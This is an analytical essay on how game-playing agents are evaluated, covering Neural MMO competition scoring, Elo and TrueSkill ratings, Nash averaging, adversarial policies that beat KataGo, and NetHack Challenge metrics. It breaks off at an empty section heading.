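The game's rules explain how an agent can live so long in such a small area. *The Neural-MMO Benchmark* (Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues, 2023), a later-dated copy of the proposal for a 2021 competition, describes them. An agent uses one unit of food per tick and gets five from a forest tile. An eaten tile has a 2.5% chance of growing back each tick, so regrowth takes 40 ticks on average. An agent that eats one tile every five ticks therefore needs only about eight forest tiles, and some water, to feed itself indefinitely. There are 221 tiles within 10 steps of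 an agent, or about half as many at the edge of the map, where agents start.

Eight tiles are enough only if no other agent eats from them. Large maps have four times as many agents as small ones but 64 times the area, so agents compete less for food. Longer survival on a large map may therefore be due more to weaker competition than to the agent's own ability.

Suarez and colleagues write that agents trained on large maps can explore "several hundred tiles into the environment", but the published averages are 10 tiles for foragers and 3 for fighters. Perhaps only a few agents went that far. If "several hundred" means at least 300, then given those averages, at most about 3% of the foragers and 1% of the fighters can have done so. The averages may instead come from a weaker stage of training, because the large-map policies were unstable and got worse when training continued.

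### Fighters in a world of fighters

The scripted fighter can do everything the scripted forager can and more, yet on small maps it survives 77 ticks, compared with 252 for the forager, and its achievement score is less than half the forager's. Suarez and colleagues explain that each bot plays against copies of itself, so the fighter faces far more dangerous opponents.

To find out whether fighting helps, an evaluator would have to put both bots among the same opponents. That comparison requires four lifetimes, and self-contained evaluation provides only two of them.

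| | Among foraging bots | Among combat bots |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging bot | 252 | Not measured |
| Combat bot | Not measured | 77 |

If a combat bot lived 300 ticks among foragers and a forager lived 40 ticks among combat bots, fighting would lengthen an agent's life whether the others were foragers or fighters, even though agents live shorter lives in a world full of fighters than in a world full of foragers. These two numbers are invented but compatible with the published ones. In tournaments, where the bots meet other kinds of agent, the combat bot has a skill rating of 1500 and the foraging bot 900.

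The kills column doesn't measure fighting skill either when agents play against copies of themselves. Every kill is also the death of another copy, so the average number of kills per agent is the share of agents killed by other copies. It can't rise much above 1, however well the agents fight. The trained fighter averaged 1.00 on small maps, which means that other copies killed nearly every one of these agents. When Suarez and colleagues moved the fighter trained on large maps to small ones, it averaged 1.01. The excess over 1 may come from attackers sharing credit for a kill.

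This also helps explain why the three small-map fighters rank in opposite orders by kills and by lifetime. The trained fighter has the most kills and the shortest life, while the scripted fighter with exploration has the fewest kills and the longest life. Ranking them by equipment gives the same order as ranking by kills. Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, but in a closed world more kills must mean more violent deaths.

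Exploration distance can also mislead, because ranking by it alone would put the transferred agent below the random wanderer, a bot that learned nothing. The transferred agent gets only 2.93 tiles from its start, compared with the wanderer's 4.46, but its achievement score is 3.15 and the wanderer's is 0.08.

### Why lifetime falls as agents improve

The same effect appears during training. The small-map agents first learn to forage and explore, and their average lifetime rises. Later they learn to fight, and lifetime and exploration fall. Finally they learn to pick out the passive computer-controlled characters, which don't fight back but give combat experience and drop armour. Their average equipment level rises throughout training.

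Better agents can have shorter lives. In an invented example, agents that only forage have a 1 in 200 chance of starving at each tick, so they live 200 ticks on average. They then improve at foraging, which lowers that risk to 1 in 250, but they also learn to fight, which adds a 1 in 100 chance per tick of dying in an attack. The total risk is now 0.004 + 0.01, or 0.014 per tick, so the average lifetime drops to about 71 ticks even though every agent has improved at both foraging and fighting.

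The reward doesn't prevent this, because each agent is trained to prolong its own life rather than the population's average lifetime. Killing a competitor may help an agent survive, even if the average lifetime falls when all agents do the same. The reward can also give little weight to later deaths. An earlier version, *Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020), used a discount factor of 0.95, so a death 50 ticks away counted for about 8% as much as an immediate one, and a death 100 ticks away for about 0.6%.

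A good policy can look like a failed one when its agents' lifetimes fall. Suarez and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of maps, then measured the agents' average lifetime on maps they had never seen.

| Training maps | Lifetime in training | Lifetime on unseen maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.1 | 52.7 |
| 32 | 61.9 | 61.6 |
| 256 | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| 16,384 | 52.3 | 53.3 |

On unseen maps, agents trained on one map and agents trained on 16,384 maps live almost equally long, but probably for different reasons. The one-map agents do worse than they did in training, a sign that they learned a particular map. The 16,384-map agents do no worse than in training. Their lifetime rose early in training, then fell as they learned to fight, and they defeat computer-controlled characters for equipment three times as often as the 32-map agents. The comparison isn't exact because the training times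 also differed.

Suarez and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Absence of Absolute Evaluation Metrics". In most single-player games, a score of 60 means roughly the same thing before and after training. In Neural MMO, the other agents are a large part of the task, so the task becomes harder as they learn. An average lifetime of 60 ticks among beginners therefore can't be compared directly with the same average among skilled fighters.

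The researchers' first remedy was to compare policies on several metrics, as in the six-column table. Rising equipment is fairly good evidence of learning here, because the reward didn't include it and shorter lives leave less time to collect it. But equipment isn't an absolute measure either, since agents compete for the same characters and can take armour from each other. With six metrics, researchers can also often find one that improved. Equipment would be stronger evidence if they had named it as the measure of progress before training began.

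### When four metrics rise together

In another experiment, Suarez and colleagues switched off combat and trained agents for one day in populations of at most 4, 32 or 256. At test time, they raised the population limit for agents trained in small populations, so that these agents also had to cope with crowding.

| Training population | Lifetime | Achievement | Exploration distance | Foraging level |
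|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.3 | 1.40 | 7.66 | 17.36 |
| 32 | 144.1 | 2.28 | 11.41 | 19.91 |
| 256 | 227.4 | 3.32 | 15.44 | 21.59 |

All four metrics rise with population size. When few agents share a map, the food near their starting point is enough, so they have no reason to learn to search elsewhere. In a crowd, they have to find food that others haven't reached. At a higher population limit, agents that had learned to forage only near their starting point exhausted the food and starved.

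The metrics probably agree here because agents can't attack. Better foragers still leave less food for their neighbours but can't kill them, so lifetime doesn't fall as it does when agents learn to fight.

The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. An agent that lives longer has more time to travel, practise foraging and pass milestones, so one improvement can raise all four numbers. From the smallest population to the largest, lifetime grows 2.5 times and exploration distance doubles, so distance per tick of life falls. Longer lives might therefore account for much of the extra distance. If the agents merely wandered, longer lives would probably not explain all of it, because the typical distance of a random walk grows with the square root of time and would rise only 1.6 times.

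Other evidence supports the conclusion that larger populations produce better explorers. Suarez and colleagues mapped where the agents went and found that agents from large populations covered the whole map, while agents from small ones stayed near where they started. *Neural MMO* (2019), the first paper on the platform, had already found that competition in large populations encourages exploration.

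Suarez's doctoral thesis, *Neural MMO* (2024), describes a test from that earlier work in which populations trained with up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents were merged two at a time into one world of fixed size. Agents from the larger population always lived longer. Because both groups faced the same opponents in the same world, their lifetimes are better evidence of relative skill than lifetimes from separate worlds.

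### What the achievement score counts

The achievement column comes closest to measuring overall competence, but its definition is hard to find. Suarez and colleagues refer readers to the supplement, but the preprint's appendices cover only training settings, population size, computing efficiency and network design. The thesis reprints the same appendices.

The 2021 competition used the same generation of the game and had a published scoring system. AIcrowd, which hosted it, lists tasks in several categories, worth 4 points if easy, 10 if normal and 25 if hard. An agent scores only for the hardest task it completes in each category. The maximum is 100 points, so there must be four categories. They are probably kills, equipment, exploration and foraging, since AIcrowd mentions foraging, combat and exploration objectives, and the 2021 paper gives a first piece of armour as an example of a milestone.

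If the table uses a similar system, achievement largely summarizes four other columns using thresholds, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. An agent that never fights could earn at most 50 points.

The table's exact scale may be different, though. Suarez, Mohanty and colleagues set the thresholds so that their own baseline agents completed easy tasks about 50% of the time, normal tasks 10% and hard tasks less than 1%. These agents would average about 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points per category, or a little over 10 in total. None of the seven small-map agents in the table reaches 8. Either the table uses other thresholds or the conditions were harder. Harder conditions are plausible because the table's small maps hold up to 256 agents, while the competition's first round had 128.

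Suarez and colleagues argue that counting each milestone only once prevents agents from farming rewards and makes the exact point values less important. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for every forest tile eaten and 10 for obtaining armour. An agent that eats 200 tiles earns 200 points, so armour hardly affects its score, and the designer has to guess how often agents will eat before choosing armour's value. If only the first tile counts, eating earns 1 point in total, and an agent that can do both in one episode gets the highest score by doing both, whatever the two values are.

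This argument works for an agent that can complete every milestone, but when agents complete only some of them, the point values can still decide the ranking. Under the 2021 rules, an agent that completes one hard task scores 25 and beats an agent that completes two normal tasks and one easy one, which scores 24. Suarez records in the thesis that a later competition cut the value of a hard task to 21. The second agent would then win by 24 to 21, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

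Counting each milestone only once doesn't prevent all repetition either, since an agent can still reach a foraging-level threshold by returning to the same safe tiles. Once it passes the highest threshold, further gains in skill don't raise its score. As in Crafter, a "hard" task may just be one that the baseline agents rarely attempted.

The table contains a counterexample to the claim that a high achievement score "somewhat guarantees complex behavior". The scripted forager, which looks for food and water, drifts towards the centre and never fights, has the highest score on both map sizes. It averages 7.56 on small maps and 28.97 on large ones, where it lives almost 13 times as long.

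Opponents affect achievement too, so AIcrowd published only skill ratings on the competition's leaderboard and left the achievement scores for participants to consult.

None of the six columns shows whether the trained forager or the trained fighter is the better player. An evaluator who values avoiding danger might prefer the forager, while one who values using all of the game's systems might prefer the fighter. The table has no separate measure of good play to check either choice against.

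Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural MMO 2.0* that even the best entries in the previous competition hadn't learned to use all of the game's systems. They suspect that the survival objective was too broad and encouraged a few dominant strategies. They redefined performance as the ability to carry out new tasks. The next competition had 1,297 tasks for training and another 63 for evaluation, according to *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

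## Competitions and skill ratings

In the 2021 table, every Neural MMO agent faced only copies of itself. Competitions avoid this by putting policies from different teams into the same world. But the organisers then have to turn thousands of match results into one ranking and decide what counts as doing well in a match. In Neural MMO, they changed what counted as doing well from one competition to the next.

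### How Elo and TrueSkill work

Elo predicts each match from the two players' ratings, then corrects the ratings by the size of its mistake. If a player has rating r and expected score E, and scores S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), the new rating is

r + K(S − E),

where K is usually 16 or 32. Suppose a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1400. The stronger player's expected score is 0.64. With K = 32, a win adds about 11.5 points to the stronger player's rating and a loss removes about 20.5. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

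In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Elo therefore uses the match-ups only to calculate each player's expected wins, so very different patterns of who beats whom can produce the same ratings.

In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel extended this approach to games with many players or teams. Their system, built at Microsoft for its Xbox gaming service, stores an estimate of each player's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. It assumes that a player's performance in a match follows a normal distribution centred on their skill, that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and that teams are ranked by performance. After each match, it adjusts the estimates to make the observed ranking more likely.

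On Xbox, a new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and the leaderboard shows μ − 3σ, which is 0 for a newcomer. A player with μ = 30 and σ = 2 therefore appears at 24, above a player with μ = 32 and σ = 5, who appears at 17. Subtracting 3σ keeps players from reaching the top after a few lucky games.

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill and Elo on games from the trial version of the shooting game Halo 2. In matches where eight players all fought each other, TrueSkill predicted the wrong order for 30.8% of pairs of players and Elo for 32.1%. TrueSkill did slightly better in two of the other three types of game and slightly worse in the third. These error rates are hard to judge because the game is designed to match players of similar skill, and nobody can reliably predict the winner of an even match.

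Herbrich and colleagues also noticed that players treated their rating as a reward. Some protected or raised it by quitting, choosing opponents carefully or cheating. Neural MMO's organisers draw opponents at random, so entrants can't pick easy ones, but they can still choose which policies to submit.

### The 2021 ratings

Suarez and colleagues gave ratings for three of the agents in their table. The other two columns repeat their small-map results for comparison.

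| Agent | Skill rating | Lifetime among copies | Achievement among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted fighter | 1500 | 76.5 | 3.45 |
| Trained fighter | 1150 | 51.9 | 3.35 |
| Scripted forager | 900 | 252.4 | 7.56 |

The forager had the longest lifetime and the highest achievement score of all seven small-map agents but the lowest rating of these three, probably because it ignores other agents. This does it little harm in a world of foragers, but in a tournament some of its neighbours attack.

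The order of the ratings is more believable than the gaps between them. On this scale, a 100-point lead means a 95% win rate. If performance varies normally, as TrueSkill assumes, the trained fighter's 350-point deficit implies that it would beat the scripted fighter less than once in 200 million games. The researchers ran only "several simulations" per tournament, so they can't have measured a win rate that low.

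Making the training software more stable later raised the trained fighter's rating from 1150 to 1600. This took it from far below the scripted fighter to 100 points above it, without a new learning algorithm. A skill rating measures a finished policy, so it can't show whether an improvement came from a better algorithm or better engineering.

### Four tasks and many ways to score

The competition at IJCAI 2022, an AI conference, received 1,679 submissions. *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes its rules and results. Each policy controlled a team of eight agents, which shared a map with 15 other teams for 1,024 steps. The team with the most points at the end won.

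| Task | Easy (4 points) | Medium (10 points) | Hard (21 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 32 metres from the start | 64 metres | 127 metres |
| Foraging | Skill level 20 | Level 35 | Level 50 |
| Equipment | Level 1 equipment | Level 10 | Level 20 |
| Combat | Defeat 1 player | Defeat 3 | Defeat 6 |

As in 2021, only the hardest tier reached in each task counted, so the maximum score was 84. A tier counted if any one of the eight agents reached it. The organisers wanted this rule to encourage specialisation, so that one agent might explore while another fought.

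Four entrants had average scores close to 68.79 but reached them in different ways. One, zhangzhang, scored high for defeating players and low for equipment. Another, kongkong, did well on foraging and equipment, which suggests it was better at using the map's resources. An evaluator who wanted good fighters would choose differently from one who wanted good foragers, but neither could make that choice from the total score.

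The exploration task also allowed a shortcut. The team called "here" walked in straight lines to raise its exploration score and spent most of its time near the edges of the map. Agents started at the edge of a map 128 tiles wide, so a straight walk to the opposite edge covered 127 tiles, exactly the distance required for the hard tier. Of the top five teams, Master_kong_kong explored the map most thoroughly but could earn no more than 21 points for it.

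Walking straight wasn't necessarily bad play, since the team "here" finished in the top five and a team of eight can spare one agent for a long walk. But the team's exploration score is weak evidence of how well its agents knew the map.

### Why the organisers stopped averaging achievement scores

Chen and colleagues decided against ranking entrants by mean achievement score because that score depends on the opponents. They compare a policy that does very well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones with a policy that does fairly well against everyone. In an invented example, the first might score 80 against weak opponents and 40 against strong ones, while the second scores 60 against both. Both policies average 60, but if 50 points usually win a match, the second would usually beat both kinds of opponent and the first only the weak ones.

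The organisers used TrueSkill to rate submissions in matches between entrants, with about 1,000 matches for each submission in the final evaluation. TrueSkill corrects for the strength of the opponents, but the achievement score still decides who wins each match. A team that gains 21 points by walking in a straight line therefore places higher in the match, and its skill rating rises.

In a separate track, entrants faced 15 built-in teams, and the organisers reported the share of ten matches that each submission won. Sixteen equally good teams would each win about 6% of matches, so winning all ten is strong evidence that a policy beats these opponents, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. A policy that wins 80% of its matches has an 11% chance of winning ten in a row. The 111 entrants who submitted anything averaged about 15 submissions each, and a policy this good would have an 82%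 chance of winning all ten matches at least once in 15 submissions.

The built-in opponents became harder over three stages. Some entrants ranked high in the first or second stage but dropped in the rankings when they faced other entrants' policies, which the organisers took as a sign of overfitting. The winning policy, by the entrant passerby, explored much less against strong opponents than against weak ones. Its exploration distance therefore depends on how dangerous its neighbours were as well as how well it can explore.

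### Points for survival and kills

The organisers removed the exact task definitions from the next competition because they thought these had limited interesting behaviour. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants' main goal was now to survive as long as possible.

A team's survival time ran until its last agent died. The team that survived longest received 10 points, and the next seven received 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Each final blow against another team's agent added half a point, so a team that survived longest and landed five final blows scored 12.5 points.

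This composite score makes a last survivor very valuable to its team. First place is worth 4 points more than second, so the runner-up needs eight more kills to tie. A single agent can win first place for its team by hiding, even after its seven teammates have died. To make hiding harder, the game included a damaging fog that closed in by one tile every 16 ticks from tick 240.

Most entrants concluded that they should avoid fights and try for the 10 points, but kills can be worth more in total. A match has 128 agents, so if each one died from another team's final blow, the teams would share 64 points for kills, compared with 32 for survival. Starvation and the fog reduce the number of kills, but a cautious team still leaves many points for others.

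The entrant realikun fought aggressively and finished first in every track. Liu and colleagues suggest that its agents grew strong while the others avoided fights, then defeated them when fighting became unavoidable late in the game. Its approach might have done worse if more of its opponents had been aggressive too. Aggression was less successful for passerby, which earned more combat points than the cautious entrant doublez but took more damage and survived less well.

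Liu and colleagues again used TrueSkill for matches between entrants, because the share of wins does not distinguish second place from last. Against built-in opponents, 22 entrants won all ten matches in the first stage, but only three did so in the second. The policy Vanilla did well in the first stage but poorly in both the second stage and the matches between entrants, so its first-stage results alone would have led people to overrate it.

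### Lifespan and completed tasks

For the 2023 competition, the organisers returned to explicit tasks. At the start of an episode, each agent received one task, such as reaching a place, obtaining an item or defeating other agents. The score was the share of tasks completed. The 63 evaluation tasks covered survival, combat, exploration, skills, items and trade.

In the first round, each submission controlled all 128 agents in its world. The organisers also recorded how long the agents lived, as a sanity check. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* reports a correlation of 0.91 between rank by average lifespan and rank by tasks completed across 86 submissions.

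This is good evidence that lifespan could roughly sort these entries. An organiser with too little computing time to test every task could have used lifespan to discard the weakest submissions. The evidence is also much more extensive than in the 2021 table, where the correlation between lifetime and achievement was based on seven agents.

Even with a correlation of 0.91, about 13% of all pairs of submissions would be in opposite orders on the two measures if both were normally distributed. Among the longest-lived tenth, the correlation would fall to about 0.7, because those submissions would differ less in lifespan. Lifespan is therefore least useful for choosing a winner, which is the main purpose of a competition. The 86 submissions may also include several versions of the same entrant's policy, which would make them fewer than 86 independent tests.

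Part of the correlation was almost unavoidable, because dead agents can't complete tasks and agents must survive longer to finish long ones. Some tasks also tested survival directly. The correlation could therefore be high even if the longer-lived agents were no better at anything else.

None of these agents was close to mastering the tasks. The best entry completed 17% of them in the first round and 25% in the final. When most agents die before they can finish, surviving longer is likely to help. Once agents usually survive long enough, they may still fail because they lack the skills to trade or obtain good equipment, and surviving longer would help much less.

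The correlation also comes from submissions that developers had mostly trained to complete tasks, so it isn't evidence of how agents trained for lifespan alone would behave. Such agents might act like the hider in the earlier example.

The leading entrants' reports contain some informal evidence on this question. Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, whose entry Takeru shared first place, tried to make their agents live longer by discouraging them from hurting other players, but this didn't significantly improve their results. They also found that their agents performed significantly better without two of the baseline's extra rewards, for recovering health and for moving in varied directions. Yao Feng, the other winner, did reward good health and stopped agents from attacking one type of computer-controlled character because those fights often killed them. Neither team set out to test lifespan as a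 metric, and both changed many other things, but their experience suggests that whether longer life helps depends on the change that produces it.

### Tuning for the wrong score

Kun Zhang, who competed as Mori, designed rewards mainly to help agents survive. Zhang first tried to maximise TotalScore, then discovered late in the contest that the organisers ranked entries by CompletedTaskCount. A second set of rewards improved TotalScore by about 10%, but came too late to affect the competition.

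Mori still finished fourth, completing 10.6% of tasks in the final compared with 6.4% for the organisers' baseline, so aiming for the wrong score had evidently not hurt it badly. But the winners completed about 25%, and nobody can tell how much of that gap came from aiming for the wrong score.

A coding error in one of Mori's rewards gave agents +0.02 for dying instead of a penalty, and Mori reports that this seemed to help. The bonus was tiny next to the reward of 3 for completing a task, and a single observation could be luck, so this isn't evidence that dying is useful. But it shows how easily trial and error can preserve a mistake when the reported number goes up.

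Mori also described searching for lucky random seeds as a practical way to raise scores, but acknowledged that this doesn't make the model more capable. The organisers guarded against this by retraining the top five entries from scratch. Four kept their ranks and matched or exceeded their original training performance. Mori's entry didn't quite reproduce, which the organisers attributed to instability between seeds rather than manipulation.

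The opponents affected the 2023 scores too. In the final, the organisers put nine policies into the same world.

| Entry | Tasks completed among copies | Tasks completed in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Yao Feng | 16.6% | 24.9% |
| Saidinesh | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| Mori | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Baseline | 6.0% | 6.4% |

Takeru completed 2.9 times as many tasks as the baseline when each faced its own copies, and 3.9 times as many in the final. The organisers explain that a strong policy faces harder opponents when it plays against its own copies. The final also used more maps, so the change in opponents may not account for the whole difference. The six policies ranked in the same order both times, which suggests that testing policies against their own copies can still rank them correctly when the differences are large.

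### Equal ratings and decisive match-ups

A rating assigns each player one number, so it works best when skill is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard exception. If three agents always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half of its matches and Elo gives all three the same rating. Elo then predicts even odds for every match, although every result is certain.

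Adding another copy of an existing agent also changes the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues showed this with three agents that beat each other in a cycle. The table below shows the same effect for rock-paper-scissors, where every pair again plays equally often and copies of scissors draw with each other.

| Copies of scissors | Rating of rock | Rating of scissors | Rating of paper | Predicted chance that rock beats paper | Actual chance |
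|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 1592 | 1500 | 1408 | 74% | 0% |
| 10 | 1884 | 1500 | 1116 | 99% | 0% |

Adding copies of scissors raises rock's rating because rock meets more opponents it can beat. With ten copies, rock leads paper by 768 points but still loses every match to paper. More matches would make the ratings more precise but would not improve their prediction for rock against paper.

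In a competition where many entrants start from the same published baseline, their policies may share a weakness. An entrant that exploits it will gain rating points from all of them. A policy that doesn't exploit it may finish lower, even if it is just as good against everyone else.

Neural MMO has a cycle in its combat rules. In the 2022 version, melee had the advantage over ranged attacks, ranged over magic, and magic over melee, and the favoured style did 1.5 times the damage. Teams can mix styles and do much more than fight, so this doesn't prove that whole policies form cycles. But a team that relies on magic would probably do better in a tournament full of melee fighters.

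Cycles also occur between strong programs in real games. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results for Zen, a Go program, and seven versions of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional players. Zen formed a cycle with two AlphaGo versions, one relying on a network that judges positions and the other on a network that suggests moves.

| Match | Elo's prediction for the first program | Actual win rate |
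|---|---|---|
| Position network against move network | 41% | 70% |
| Move network against Zen | 67% | 100% |
| Zen against position network | 42% | 60% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while an extended version that gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles picks the right one in all three. But *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that those extra numbers don't by themselves rank the players.

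Elo can rate one player above another that beats it, even without a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example with four players in which the first beats all the others, the second beats the third and fourth, and the third beats the fourth. Elo rates the third player above the second because the second wins narrowly and loses heavily to the first, whereas the third loses narrowly and beats the fourth by a wide margin. This order is suitable if the evaluator wants to know how much each player wins overall, but not if they want to predict who wins when the second and third players meet.

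### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with copies. They treat evaluation as a game in which two people each choose an agent to send into a match. The method finds a mix of agents that no other choice can beat on average, then rates every agent by its results against that mix. With two copies of scissors, rock and paper each get a weight of one third and each copy of scissors gets one sixth. All four agents then have the same rating, as they should.

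The researchers applied a version of the same idea to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied with the best agents, although other averages had suggested that agents were ahead. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the agents of the time. The choice of games can therefore distort an average score, just as the choice of opponents distorts a rating.

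Nash averaging depends on which agents are available, and a small change in the results can move all the weight to one agent. It also sets how much each opponent counts, and a user may have good reasons to weight them differently. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that the method applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it can't directly rate 16 Neural MMO teams on the same map. The paper proposes a rating that works for more general games and, like Nash averaging, doesn't change when copies of an agent are added.

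No such correction can account for an opponent that nobody has entered. In Go, researchers went looking for one.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself. The researchers trained another agent, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. In both training and test games, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

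Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played directly from its network, without searching ahead. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

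The adversary itself plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 online games against the public it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

No single rating can describe all these results. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's Elo rating at about 4500 with only 512 visits, when the best human player was rated 3845. By Elo's formula, that human would win about 2% of games against it. The adversary would be rated about 620 points above KataGo if we counted only its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but thousands of points below if we counted its games against the public instead. As Wang and colleagues state, their estimate of KataGo's strength assumes that Elo ratings are transitive, and their adversary breaks this assumption.

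KataGo's rating is still a good guide to ordinary games, because almost none of its usual opponents play like the adversary. Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computing power to train the adversary as had been used to train KataGo, so the weakness wasn't trivial to find. But once it was known, a Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public server.

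Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a beginner should win none. A tournament among the three programs would have shown which was strongest without revealing the flaw they shared.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A network trained this way won all 50 games against the original adversary, even with little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

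In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences in more detail. They tested later networks from KataGo's own programme, which had at least twice as much training on such positions. They also ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the vulnerability.

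| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The two results at 512 visits come from different attacks than the two at 65,536, and more search generally helps the defender, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The transformer-based program also lost to ring attacks, so the old network design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training a program against itself is responsible, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spots may never discover them.

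The defences did make KataGo harder to beat at high search settings, and attackers needed more computing power for each gain in win rate. Each defended program also did well against the attacks it had trained on, so an evaluator who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat.

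Neural MMO's competitions tested policies against opponents that their developers had not seen, but those opponents were trying to win the tournament rather than defeat one particular rival. Chen and colleagues released 20 of the policies submitted in 2022, so researchers could run a stricter test by training a team against a fixed copy of a highly rated policy and measuring how far that policy's results fall.

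## NetHack scores checked against human games

In a competition, a policy's rating depends on who else enters. NetHack is a single-player game with a clear way to win, so researchers can check how its metrics relate to winning, at least for human players. By 2020, one public server, NetHack Alt.org, had recordings of more than five million human games.

### Too few wins to rank agents

Küttler and colleagues would consider NetHack solved once an agent wins ten games in a row, in dungeons it has never seen and with a random character each time. An agent that won 90% of its games would pass this test on only 35% of attempts. The longest human winning streak on NetHack Alt.org was 61 games as of October 2020, though that player may have chosen the characters.

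Experts usually take tens of thousands of turns to win NetHack, and an average winning game can take hundreds of thousands. Death is permanent, so one mistake can mean starting over in a new dungeon.

In 2021, Facebook AI Research and several partners ran the NetHack Challenge, a public competition for NetHack agents. The organisers report in a post on the competition's website that no agent won any of more than half a million evaluation games, so ranking entries by wins alone would have left them all tied.

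The organisers ran 4,096 games for each submission in the final phase. An agent that wins one game in 10,000 has a 66% chance of winning none of them, and an agent that wins half as often has an 81% chance. Running more games would help only if some agents were already close to winning, so researchers need a metric that starts to rise long before the first win.

### What the in-game score adds up

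NetHack's score rises with dungeon depth, kills, gold and knowledge of items. Eating also raises it, as Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) note in *BALROG*. Killing monsters probably contributed most to the scores of the 2021 agents. RAPH, one of the leading teams, wrote that it accounts for most of the score.

Küttler and colleagues called the score sensible because it depends on things players usually do more of as they get further. But they doubted that training agents to maximise it would be enough to win the game.

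In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the competition's organisers (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) sampled 20,000 winning human games and found an average score of 6.98 million. That is more than 570 times the 12,200 points a win requires at minimum. They take this as evidence that a high score generally goes with good play, except among experts who keep their score low on purpose.

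Küttler and colleagues report that winning scores on NetHack Alt.org, for the version of the game they used, ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. Scores near the minimum must be rare, and the average may be well above a typical winning score because a few very high scores can raise it.

These figures come only from games that people won, so they show what a winner is likely to score but not how likely a player with a given score is to win. Some bots in the 2021 competition scored over 100,000 points, about eight times the minimum for a win, and still lost. To find out whether players who score 5,000 points are more likely to learn to win than those who score 1,000, researchers would have to follow both groups and count how many later did.

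### The 2021 ranking

The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. No team could win a game, so in practice the teams competed on median score.

The competition ran for 144 days and received 631 submissions. AutoAscend, a program with no neural network, had the best median score, about 5,300. The NetHack Wiki counts anything below 2,000 as a beginner's score, or below 1,000 for a Wizard. Hambro and colleagues place 5,300 only just above that level, and it is less than half the minimum score for a win.

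The organisers gave each agent a random starting character, and some characters are much stronger than others. AutoAscend scored more than 30,000 in one in twenty of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter. It usually did far worse as a Healer or Tourist. The organisers wanted agents that could play any character, and after the competition they still defended using the median score because it encourages robust play.

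A median also leaves out most of what happens in the best games. Suppose an agent scores 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 60,000 in five games. Its median is 5,000 and its mean is 15,400. If it quits the best game at 6,000 points, the mean drops to 4,600 but the median stays at 5,000. If it instead raises its two worst scores to 5,500 each, the median rises to 5,500. A team can therefore raise its median by protecting its weak characters, but not by sending its strong ones deeper.

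### Quitting, camping and starving

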